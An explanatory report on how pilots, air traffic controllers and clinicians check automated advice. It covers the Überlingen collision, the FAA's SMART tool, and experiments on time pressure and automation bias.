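On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard were heading for the same point at 36,000 feet, near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigator BFU, reconstructs what the crews did.

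Fifty seconds before a Tupolev and a Boeing collided, both crews heard "Traffic, traffic" from TCAS, the on-board collision-avoidance system. Seven seconds later the controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev to descend. As he finished speaking, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot said that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The Boeing's captain followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

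The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by then. If the Boeing had ignored its TCAS directive and stayed level, it would have passed well above the Tupolev. If the Tupolev had climbed, the two would have moved apart. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

The Tupolev's pilots had no time to work out whether the controller or the computer had better information. But a crew that hears "climb" from its on-board system can infer that the crew of another aircraft with the same system is probably hearing "descend". A crew can't infer this from a controller's instruction, and this controller didn't know about either system's directive. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after it sounded, but he didn't notice the message. He was working alone at two workstations, and his screen's conflict alert was out of service for maintenance.

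Looking out of the window didn't help much. The Tupolev's commander said he could see the other aircraft nearly a minute before the collision. Later, as the Tupolev descended towards the other aircraft's path, the navigator said it would pass beneath them.

Pilots now have a clear rule for this situation, but the Tupolev's crew did not. Their operations manual gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU listed incomplete and contradictory regulations among the causes. Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a directive even against a controller's instruction. It reasoned, as quoted by FlightGlobal, that the design of TCAS "provides only one procedure" after a directive, which is to follow it.

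In a 2002 letter to states, ICAO warned that moving opposite to a directive can bring the aircraft closer together. Even so, EUROCONTROL says pilots sometimes ignore directives or respond the wrong way because they misread the display, give priority to the controller or trust their own eyes.

Pilots are expected to follow directives from TCAS, the on-board collision-avoidance system, almost automatically. This rule is sensible because a pilot's own judgement is poor in the seconds before a possible collision, and because any deviation from the directive can defeat the other crew's manoeuvre. The rule does seem to endorse automation bias officially, since a pilot who follows every directive will also follow the wrong ones. The same reasoning doesn't apply to sepsis alerts in hospitals, because most of them are false and no other patient's safety depends on the nurse giving the fluids.

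### Choosing where to land

Pilots can question advice much more usefully when they have to divert (land somewhere other than the planned destination). In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested several forms of advice on 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each pilot sat alone at a desktop flight simulator with a tablet beside it.

The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight. All the groups had a map and a table of nearby airports, with weather, runways, flying time and fuel. The first group had nothing else. The second also got up to three recommended airports once an emergency began. The third, with "continuous support", got no recommendations but saw yellow and red highlights marking possible problems at each airport, even during normal flight. The fourth had the highlights in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.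 A hand-tuned scoring formula produced the advice, so this wasn't machine learning either, but the formula used so many criteria that pilots couldn't easily tell why an airport ranked first.

Every pilot then faced the same three problems. After an engine failed on the climb out of Geneva, 30 of the 32 chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, as the system recommended. When a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea north of Tenerife, 31 chose Casablanca. Nearly all the pilots without AI support made the same choices, so the advice can't have had much influence on those choices.

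In the last problem, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the system recommended nearby Hanover. Hanover looked fine in the table, but other flights bound for Hamburg were diverting there too. The table didn't include traffic, and the researchers had warned pilots that the system used only the information in the table. They counted pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic as over-reliant.

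| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure, compared with no AI support |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Recommendations alone probably did make pilots overlook the traffic, since a gap as large as six against one would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the study was designed to compare recommendations with continuous support, and there the gap is six against four. If the two designs were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 30% of the time. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a later paper that returns to the experiment, says that continuous support led to less over-reliance, but eight pilots per group are too few to establish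 that.

The highlights also caused problems. Berlin was a good alternative to Hanover, but the system marked its slightly wet runways in red. Pilots without the highlights barely mentioned the runways, but some who saw the red marks became less inclined to choose Berlin, even though they agreed that the braking conditions were fine. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good", one explained. The highlights in the trauma teams' information synthesis could have the same effect.

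The times in the table are averages with wide margins of error. Recommendations saved 85 seconds on average, but the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a saving of almost three minutes. In the heart attack case, recommendations alone did not clearly save time, because pilots without them simply checked the nearest airport. Pilots who had both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though chance could explain that difference too. When Hamburg closed, there was no rush, and the groups took about the same time.

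Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute the faster decisions to planning ahead. Several pilots with the highlights had already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only had to confirm their plan. Pilots who hadn't prepared had to start checking the recommendation when it appeared. Planning ahead helped less after the engine failure, because the pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine while the aircraft flew on. It also didn't help much with Hamburg, because the pilots had prepared for a quick landing rather than a closed destination.

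When asked afterwards what they valued, 30 of the 32 pilots mentioned the quick overview of information they would otherwise have to gather from several places. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or saw no use for them. One pilot without AI support worried that if you had to double-check everything, "you'll probably need ages to figure it all out".

Only three pilots asked why the system had made a particular recommendation. Seventeen wanted to know what its numbers included, such as whether the fuel figure counted the final reserve or the flying time included the approach. A pilot can act on that information in seconds. Developers who add a long explanation of the algorithm may be answering a question few pilots ask.

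### What a second pilot adds

Many airlines teach a decision routine called FOR-DEC. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check, and the dash marks a pause for thought before the decision. Crews following the routine gather facts before favouring an airport, consider alternatives, and reassess after acting. One pilot in the study said that working through it properly can take half an hour, and that a crew with little time may have to rely on instinct.

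All 32 pilots fitted the tablet into this routine, but they shortened the routine when they had little time. In the heart attack case, many looked only at the first airport in the list and checked it for problems, which is close to what Klein's fire officers did. When Hamburg was closed, the pilots asked what the airline preferred, looked for airports they knew and compared several.

Pilots can also check each other's judgement, provided the second pilot forms an opinion before hearing the first one's. A participant said that a captain who names a preferred airport will usually get agreement. He preferred to keep the question open and "let the other one say it so that there is redundancy". Cognitive forcing applies the same idea to software by having users form an opinion before they see the system's advice.

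Suppose each of two pilots has a 75% chance of overlooking the traffic at Hanover, as in the group given only recommendations. If they think independently, both will overlook it 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). If the first officer just agrees with the captain, the figure stays at 75%. At the 1-in-8 rate from the group without AI support, two independent pilots would both overlook it less than 2% of the time. Real pilots share a screen and much of their training, so their mistakes won't be fully independent. The experiment tested pilots alone, so it didn't measure how much a colleague would have helped.

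A second opinion also helps only if someone acts on it. Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit, and the copilot pointed out the conflict between TCAS and the controller within about three seconds. He spoke up again when TCAS called for a stronger climb. But he had no official role on that flight, and none of his colleagues backed his objection or said that TCAS had priority. Under today's rule, he could have said that they were required to climb, which a captain would find much harder to dismiss than a question.

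### When the autopilot hands back control

Crews also have to cope when automation disconnects. On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. The autopilot was conventional automation, not a learned model, and its designers intended it to disconnect when its data were unreliable.

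The captain was resting, so two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, without reliable airspeed readings. The one at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that the crew never identified the stall, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

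The warning then became confusing. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and returned when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

Four minutes is far longer than a crew gets with TCAS. But a TCAS directive specifies the action, whereas these pilots first had to find out what was wrong, and they had been monitoring an aircraft that was flying itself. Keeping a human in the cockpit as a backup is therefore of little use unless that person has practised the particular takeover. A sudden takeover can also go wrong when the pilot knows exactly what to do, as it did on the United flight into San Francisco, where passengers were injured.

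### Emergency autoland and learned advisers

Garmin Autoland takes control from the pilot, and is meant mainly for when the pilot can no longer fly. It can start automatically, or anyone on board, including a passenger, can start it by pressing a button. The system selects an airport, contacts air traffic control and lands the plane. Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, reports that US and European regulators approved it for another aircraft type in September.

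*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the only recorded activation in a real emergency by mid-October, on the King Air over Colorado, ended in a safe landing. The crew chose to monitor the system. One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing its first test. It's also an unusual test of oversight, because the usual user would be a passenger who couldn't tell whether the chosen airport was a good one. But that passenger would have little choice except to trust the system, because nobody on board could fly the aircraft.

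Regulators have approved TCAS, ACAS Xa and Autoland, none of which is a learned model. Language models for pilots are at a much earlier stage. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes an adviser that connects a language model to a flight simulator, with an initial evaluation by professional pilots. One suggested use is recommending an alternate airport after a system failure. Its developers would need to find out whether pilots notice when it omits something, as the simpler system omitted the traffic at Hanover.

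## How do air traffic controllers use automated advice?

An air traffic controller's main concern is the traffic that was missing from the pilots' table at Hanover. Some controllers get automated advice about aircraft minutes from each other, some get it about the order of arrivals, and traffic managers now get it about congestion still hours away. These jobs allow very different amounts of time for checking the advice, so a claim about "AI in air traffic control" means little unless it specifies which job the software does.

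### From three minutes to several days

En route controllers in the United States usually have to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Controllers call it a conflict when two aircraft are on course to be closer than both limits at the same time.

Suppose two jets at the same height are flying straight at each other, 80 miles apart, each covering 8 miles a minute. They will meet in five minutes. If the controller turns one of them by 20 degrees, the turn has to begin at least 1.8 minutes before that for the jets to pass five miles apart. She therefore has

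5 − 1.8 = 3.2 minutes

to notice the conflict, choose a solution, give the instruction by radio and hear the pilot read it back. That is generous compared with a TCAS directive, but she may have a dozen other aircraft to deal with.

Software has helped controllers keep aircraft apart for decades, mostly without machine learning. A conflict alert warns the controller that two aircraft are about to get too close, typically about two minutes ahead. Zurich's alert was out of service on the night of the Überlingen collision. A conflict probe projects flight plans forward and can find conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended developing decision aids that also help controllers resolve conflicts.

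Controllers also put arriving aircraft in order. If a runway can take a landing every two minutes and 36 aircraft arrive evenly over an hour, the last one will land about 12 minutes late. Software can work out a landing time for each aircraft while it is still far enough away to absorb some of the delay by slowing down. A controller who dislikes the suggested order can easily swap two aircraft at that stage, but near the runway the same change may mean sending one of them round again.

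Planning traffic flow is a separate job. Traffic managers, who don't talk to pilots, compare the number of flights heading for an area with the number it can handle. They can delay departures or change routes, often hours ahead.

### What SMART predicts, and for whom

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) new AI tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is for this last job. The FAA began using it on September 21, 2026, in the airspace around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington. The company Air Space Intelligence builds it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports the FAA's November 10 announcement that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centres.

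The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a "planning layer" that works alongside the agency's existing systems. SMART combines airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other data to predict traffic flows and "potential conflicts". These conflicts are mostly schedules and routes that would put too many flights in one place, rather than two aircraft about to collide.

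Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, says nobody at the agency can see all the nation's traffic in a single picture. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), he calls the system "woefully unorganized" and says fairly small changes to schedules and routes could prevent bottlenecks.

The FAA's SMART tool works hours or days ahead, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). FLYING had earlier described plans to predict weather and traffic months in advance. But the FAA also says that SMART updates its recommendations throughout the day, so some of them may leave much less time. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA would first use SMART to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather, and later to coordinate schedules and routes before departure.

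According to Ryan, FAA specialists in Washington look at SMART's output first, then send scheduling recommendations to the FAA's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The center passes them to individual facilities, where managers decide whether to adopt them. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that controllers themselves can "heed or ignore" the recommendations. The two accounts may describe different steps, but the difference matters because a controller whose manager has already accepted a plan may see only a change in arriving traffic, with no recommendation to reject.

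A traffic manager with three hours to spare can wait for a newer weather forecast, telephone an airline or compare the prediction with the FAA's older systems. These checks are better than those available to a pilot or a trauma physician, but an error can still reach the controller as an urgent problem. Suppose a sector, the block of airspace that one controller or a small team handles, can take 15 aircraft at once. Managers approve a plan after SMART predicts 14, but a storm moves faster than forecast and 19 arrive. The controller then has minutes to keep the extra aircraft apart.

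### What critics object to

In an October 9 letter published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART. They had seen no reports of safety tests. Several sources had told them that frontline aviation safety workers heard about the launch only days beforehand or not at all, which left no time for training.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace. His department added that the software only produces recommendations for experts to consider. If so, a software error is less likely to lead directly to a collision, but neither Duffy nor his department answered the question about testing. A bad forecast can overload a sector even if the software never gives an aircraft an instruction. Ryan reports that the FAA didn't answer the lawmakers'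 questions about testing and training in its November announcement either.

The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide rollout, but the FAA announced the expansion on day 50. Less than a week before the launch, Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers*).

Some of the worry may come from misunderstanding what SMART does. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that Representative Don Beyer of Virginia said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his concerns. Beyer still signed the letter a week later.

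The controllers' union insists that "Humans will separate airplanes", as its president, Nick Daniels, says in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. The FAA says the same. In E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, Air Space Intelligence, which makes SMART, and Thales, another company involved in the project, said that the tool would not replace controllers' second-by-second decisions. This limit answers much of the objection in Higgins (2025), *Air traffic control isn't the place for AI, aviation CEO says*, where an aviation executive warned, a year before SMART's launch, against ever giving "the full reins to a computer".

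Automation bias is a harder objection to answer. The lawmakers pointed out that people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations, especially when overworked, and that the country is short of controllers. The FAA responds that its staff must review every recommendation. But if the specialists, the command center and local managers who review it all look at the same forecast, each may assume that somebody else has checked it. The review would be stronger if at least one of them had to start from different data.

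The lawmakers also asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether the FAA records overrides. Without records of overrides, it would be very hard to find out whether the human checks work. If managers reject recommendations, the FAA could later compare the predicted congestion with what happened. It would learn less from accepted recommendations, because if the congestion never appears, either the new schedule prevented it or the prediction was wrong.

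Airline officials doubted that SMART was "ready to immediately transform flight operations", according to a Politico report quoted by the lawmakers. The FAA's best evidence to the contrary is its early results. Ryan reports that by November 10 the FAA had rerouted 180 flights with SMART's help, and that by the FAA's own figures each flight saved, on average, 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day and a total of 30 hours of flying time saved. These results are a respectable start but hardly a transformation, and the savings depend on an estimate of how long each flight would otherwise have taken. The figures also don't cover safety or recommendations that turned out badly.

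Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that other critics say SMART won't solve air traffic control's bigger problems. However, the FAA is also replacing radar, radios and voice switches. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, argues in *Air Traffic Control Is Breaking. Software Can Fix It* that critical infrastructure "fails slowly, then all at once". He sees better software as part of the solution, but he has a commercial interest because his company sells it. Better planning could spread the work more evenly among controllers, but it can't fix the shortage of them.

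### Advice about a single conflict

Advice on keeping two particular aircraft apart would come much closer to the controller's core task. Most of what researchers know about it comes from simulators, where they can create a conflict without endangering anyone.

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers a tool that pointed out conflicts but left the solution to them. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less mental workload. In a second experiment the tool was imperfect, and controllers using it were worse at detecting a conflict it handled wrongly than they were without it. A tool can therefore improve average performance while making people worse at catching the conflicts it gets wrong.

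Advice that names a solution adds another difficulty, because most conflicts have several good ones. A controller can turn either aircraft left or right, or change its altitude or speed. One controller may prefer to send the slower aircraft behind the faster one, while a colleague would rather have one of them climb, and both solutions can be safe.

In *Strategic Conformance* (2016), Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested whether controllers accept automated advice more readily when it matches their own solutions. Sixteen professional controllers first solved a set of traffic conflicts themselves. Later they worked through more traffic with what they believed was automated advice. Some of it was their own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's sound but different one. The researchers disguised the repeated conflicts, for instance by rotating the traffic on the screen, so that controllers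 wouldn't recognise them.

The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. Since their colleagues' solutions were also sound, many of the rejections had little to do with safety. Overrides are therefore not necessarily evidence of careful oversight, because a controller who rejects a fifth of the advice may be catching errors or may simply prefer to turn aircraft the other way.

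The controllers also rejected some of their own solutions. They may have distrusted anything that seemed to come from a computer, or they may not always solve the same problem in the same way. If their solutions do vary, even a perfect copy of a controller's habits would sometimes give her advice she didn't want.

### Software that learns a controller's style

Machine learning offers a way to produce such advice for conflicts the controller hasn't seen before. In *Toward Individual-Sensitive Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues trained networks of a type widely used for image recognition. From diagrams of the speeds and headings that would lead an aircraft into a conflict, the networks learned to predict how a particular person would resolve it. Accurate prediction is only a first step, because a controller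 may not want advice from a computer even when it matches what she would do.

A later European project, MAHALO, tested personalized advice with professional controllers. It varied how closely the advice matched the individual controller and how much the display explained. *Personalized and Transparent AI Support for ATC Conflict Detection and Resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports mixed results, with neither more personal nor better explained advice consistently working best. The case for personal advice is therefore weaker than the 2016 experiment alone would suggest.

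Advice that copies the controller also has a more basic drawback. It is easy to accept because it adds so little. Suppose her first idea is poor in 20 of 1,000 conflicts. Software that imitates her perfectly will recommend all 20 poor ideas, and she will probably feel reassured. If the software instead always found a sound solution of its own, and she followed it 60% of the time when it differed from hers, it would correct 12 of the 20. But its solutions would also differ from many of her 980 good ideas, and each difference would take some of her 3.2 minutes.

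A sensible compromise might be for the software to match the controller's style when several solutions are about equally safe, and to depart from it only when hers is clearly worse. Disagreement would then be rare, and she would have reason to take it seriously. This would require a reliable measure of safety that doesn't come from her past choices.

### Taking back control in heavy traffic

Software could also resolve conflicts by itself and leave the controller to supervise. Controllers use "the picture" to mean knowing where each aircraft is, what they have told it to do and what they plan to do with it next. Active control keeps the picture up to date with almost no extra effort, because a controller can't give an instruction without looking at the aircraft and thinking about where it will go. A supervisor still sees every position and height on the screen, but she may not know why the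 software turned one aircraft north, or that it was about to stop another one's descent.

In *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (2001), Metzger and Parasuraman had controllers in a simulator either direct traffic or monitor it while pilots chose their own routes. In heavy traffic, the controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored. Pilots, not software, had taken over the decisions, but either way controllers lose the habit of deciding where each aircraft goes.

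If the software fails, the supervisor has to rebuild her picture of the traffic before she can use it. Suppose she needs 10 seconds per aircraft. With 12 aircraft, that takes two minutes, which is less than the 3.2 minutes before the two jets in the earlier example meet. With 30 aircraft, it takes five minutes, which is too long. She would naturally start with the most dangerous pair, but one of the main uses of the picture is finding that pair.

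Automation is most attractive when traffic is heavy. In *Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance for NextGen* (2008), Prevot, Homola and Mercer simulated traffic at up to three times then-current levels to test whether automation could help controllers handle it. If it can, and airlines fill the extra capacity, controllers will have to back up the automation in traffic too heavy for anyone to manage by hand.

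When one controller relieves another, the newcomer watches the traffic and gets a briefing before taking over. When software fails suddenly, the controller who takes over gets no briefing unless the designers have prepared one, such as a continuously saved list of the instructions already sent and those due in the next few minutes. The controller also needs regular practice at working the sector by hand and fewer aircraft to handle. Neighbouring sectors can hold traffic back, but an aircraft two minutes from the boundary will probably enter anyway.

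A planning tool can therefore affect how hard it is to recover from a failure, even though it never separates two aircraft. The FAA wants SMART to make the most of existing airspace and create room for new airlines and air taxis. Controllers will have more slack when something breaks if SMART does this by smoothing out peaks in traffic, but less if the FAA uses the gain to keep every sector close to its limit. The lawmakers asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during an outage. It would also be worth asking how well controllers can handle the traffic it has planned under those conditions.

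## Does time pressure make people accept wrong outputs?

The members of Congress who wrote to the FAA argued that overworked people rely too much on automated recommendations. Experiments partly support this. Hurried people seem to accept more wrong advice when they see it before forming their own view. When they answer first, hurrying has less effect, and it can make them ignore advice that would have corrected them. However, much of this evidence comes from online volunteers solving puzzles, and the studies of professionals either were small or gave participants plenty of time.

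### Why the first answer has an advantage

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it, even when that information is irrelevant. People start from the anchor and adjust, but adjusting takes effort, so they stop at the first answer that seems plausible, and they stop sooner when they have less time.

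Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, treat a model's output as an anchor of this kind. For a yes-or-no decision, they write

odds of "yes" = (evidence)^α × (model's output)^β × (prior belief)^γ.

Each bracket holds a ratio that measures how strongly that item favours "yes" over "no". A perfectly rational person gives all three ratios a weight of 1. Someone anchored on the model has a β above 1, and someone who clings to an earlier opinion has a γ above 1.

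Suppose a physician has to decide whether a patient is bleeding internally. Her examination favours bleeding by 6 to 1, the model's output favours no bleeding by 4 to 1, and she had no opinion beforehand. The combined odds of bleeding are 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so she correctly decides that the patient is bleeding. If she is hurried and takes in only part of the evidence from the examination, α, the exponent on the examination's odds, might fall from 1 to 0.5. The combined odds are then √6 ÷ 4, or about 0.6, and she accepts the wrong output. Her trust in the model hasn't increased, but she has less evidence to weigh against it.

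If she had seen the patient earlier and already thought bleeding three times as likely as not, she would still get odds of about 1.8 for bleeding when hurried, and would reject the output. Here her first impression keeps her from accepting a wrong output, but a mistaken one would lead her to reject a correct output in the same way. Time pressure should therefore favour whichever came first, the model's output or the operator's own view.

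### When the model answers first

Rastogi and colleagues tested the first half of this prediction on 47 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants predicted whether a student would pass or fail a class, using facts such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 more with the model's prediction shown and a time limit of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of these, the researchers had reversed a correct model prediction.

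Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The fitted trend is an increase of about one percentage point per second, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.1 to 1.8. Fifteen extra seconds could therefore raise the rejection rate by as little as 1.5 points or as much as 27. Each participant saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, which helps explain the uncertainty.

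In the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the model only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The extra seconds seem to have helped them reject bad advice without making them more suspicious of everything else. If that held elsewhere, the value of 15 more seconds would depend on how often the model is wrong:

gain in accuracy = share of outputs that are wrong × 19 percentage points.

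Taking 25 minutes longer over 100 decisions, people would make about one more correct decision with a model that is wrong 5% of the time, and between seven and eight more with a model that is wrong 40% of the time. Rastogi's participants gave up nothing by using the extra time, since they couldn't move on until it ran out, but a nurse would have to take it from another patient.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 316 online participants chose medicines for fictional sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation immediately. Others answered first, then saw it and could change their answer. About half the participants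 also had on-screen timers showing a recommended limit of one minute per alien, but they could keep working after the minute was up.

The researchers counted over-reliance whenever a participant gave the AI's answer and that answer was wrong or second-best.

| | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Average score, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | 41% | 59% | 41 | 74% |
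| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 55 | 76% |

The rise from 41% to 59% is the clearest evidence in these experiments that hurrying makes people accept flawed advice. But an earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 participants, found a smaller rise, from 51% to 56%, which chance could explain. Participants in that experiment alternated between working with and without a timer, and they kept working fast once the timer was gone, which would have hidden part of the effect. If the same happens in hospitals, a physician who learns to use a tool on a rushed shift may check it no more carefully on a quiet one.

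Under time pressure, participants who saw the AI's advice first still scored far higher than those who had no AI (74% compared with 51%). They followed more of the bad advice, but they also benefited from the good advice in less time.

### When the person answers first

Over-reliance rose less, from 36% to 44%, among participants who had answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) examined this arrangement more closely by separately varying the time limits for studying the problem before giving a first answer and for reconsidering after seeing the AI's suggestion.

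The effect of the first limit depended on the task. The second had a clearer effect. Contrary to the usual worry, people followed the AI more when they had longer to reconsider. They tended to keep their first answer, as most participants did in the trauma experiment. A short time for reconsidering can therefore protect people from wrong suggestions, but it also stops them from using right ones.

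This may partly explain why older studies disagree. The pathology researchers discussed below cite a 2008 experiment in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and a 2022 experiment in which it made them depend on it less. It is too simple to say that time pressure increases automation bias without specifying who answers first and which part of the decision is short of time.

### How often pathologists go wrong, and by how much

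Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests need a minimum share to be reliable. In Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff made this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the output of a real machine-learning model. The model was very accurate on about half the images and much less reliable on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

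The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the model (7%), a participant who had been right without the model followed it to the wrong side. This happened equally often with and without the countdown (19 cases each). In another 29 cases, the model led participants to correct a wrong estimate.

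The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those in which pathologists couldn't make this mistake because the model was right or they had already been wrong, so it isn't the chance that a pathologist accepts wrong advice. If only a fifth of the estimates gave participants a chance to make the mistake, they made it about a third of the time. However, the model may not have caused all 38 errors. Someone who estimates 27% one day might say 23% two weeks later without any advice. No participants repeated their estimates without the model, so the experiment can't show how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

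Time pressure may have affected the size of the errors. When participants followed the model to the wrong side, their estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure seems to make automation bias more severe. But each group had 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so by a rough calculation the margin of error on that 8.4-point difference is about 12 points either way. Across all the images, participants using the model were off by nearly the same amount with the countdown (12.2 points) as without it (11.7).

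A third measure gives a firmer result. It compares how far someone moved from their first estimate with how far they still were from the model's figure:

reliance = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + distance remaining).

The measure of how far pathologists moved from their first estimate toward the model's ranges from 0, for ignoring the model, to 1, for copying it. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a small increase but one that chance is unlikely to explain. At these averages, if a pathologist's first estimate was 20% and the model's was 40%, her final estimate would be 29.8% without the countdown and 31% with it.

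Moving about halfway towards the model's estimate isn't necessarily a bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), a further analysis of the experiment, describes the model's influence as anchoring because its estimate counted for nearly as much as the participant's own first estimate. The paper also notes that averaging the two is generally a rational response to well-meant, independent advice, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards the advice they get. More experienced participants relied on the model less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

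When the model's figure matched a participant's earlier, mistaken estimate, the participant tended to end up closer to the model's figure and feel more confident (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*). The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this pattern, but it seemed to weaken it, perhaps because an estimate made two weeks earlier had less influence than the figure on the screen.

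### Did the intensive care physicians have an easy test?

The most realistic experiment on catching unsafe advice had no time pressure. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians prescribed doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommended doses and could change their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the AI's recommendation.

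The researchers invented the six recommendations and made two of them unsafe. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. For another 9% of the unsafe ones, they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have caught the error. About 6 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone through unchallenged. The 29% leaves out requests for help, so the abstract's comparison of it with the combined 92% isn't fair.

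Physicians also refused 29% of the safe recommendations, which is a problem as well. A third of the recommendations in this experiment were unsafe, and a hospital would not use a model that unsafe. If 10 in every 1,000 were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, they would refuse about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. Some of those refusals might be reasonable, since nobody knows the best doses for sepsis and the physicians' own prescriptions varied widely. But a model that physicians refuse so often won't save them much time.

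The unsafe advice was probably easy to spot without much checking. In one scenario, the AI recommended far more vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may have made the physicians look better at catching errors than they would be in practice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) covers the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the AI's by an average of 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute when the advice was safe, which is about how far a typical physician was from the group's average anyway. The average difference was 0.30 when the advice was unsafe, more than seven times as large.

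The physicians also had two advantages that operators often lack. They had already chosen their own doses, so they could compare them with the AI's, and they took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient.

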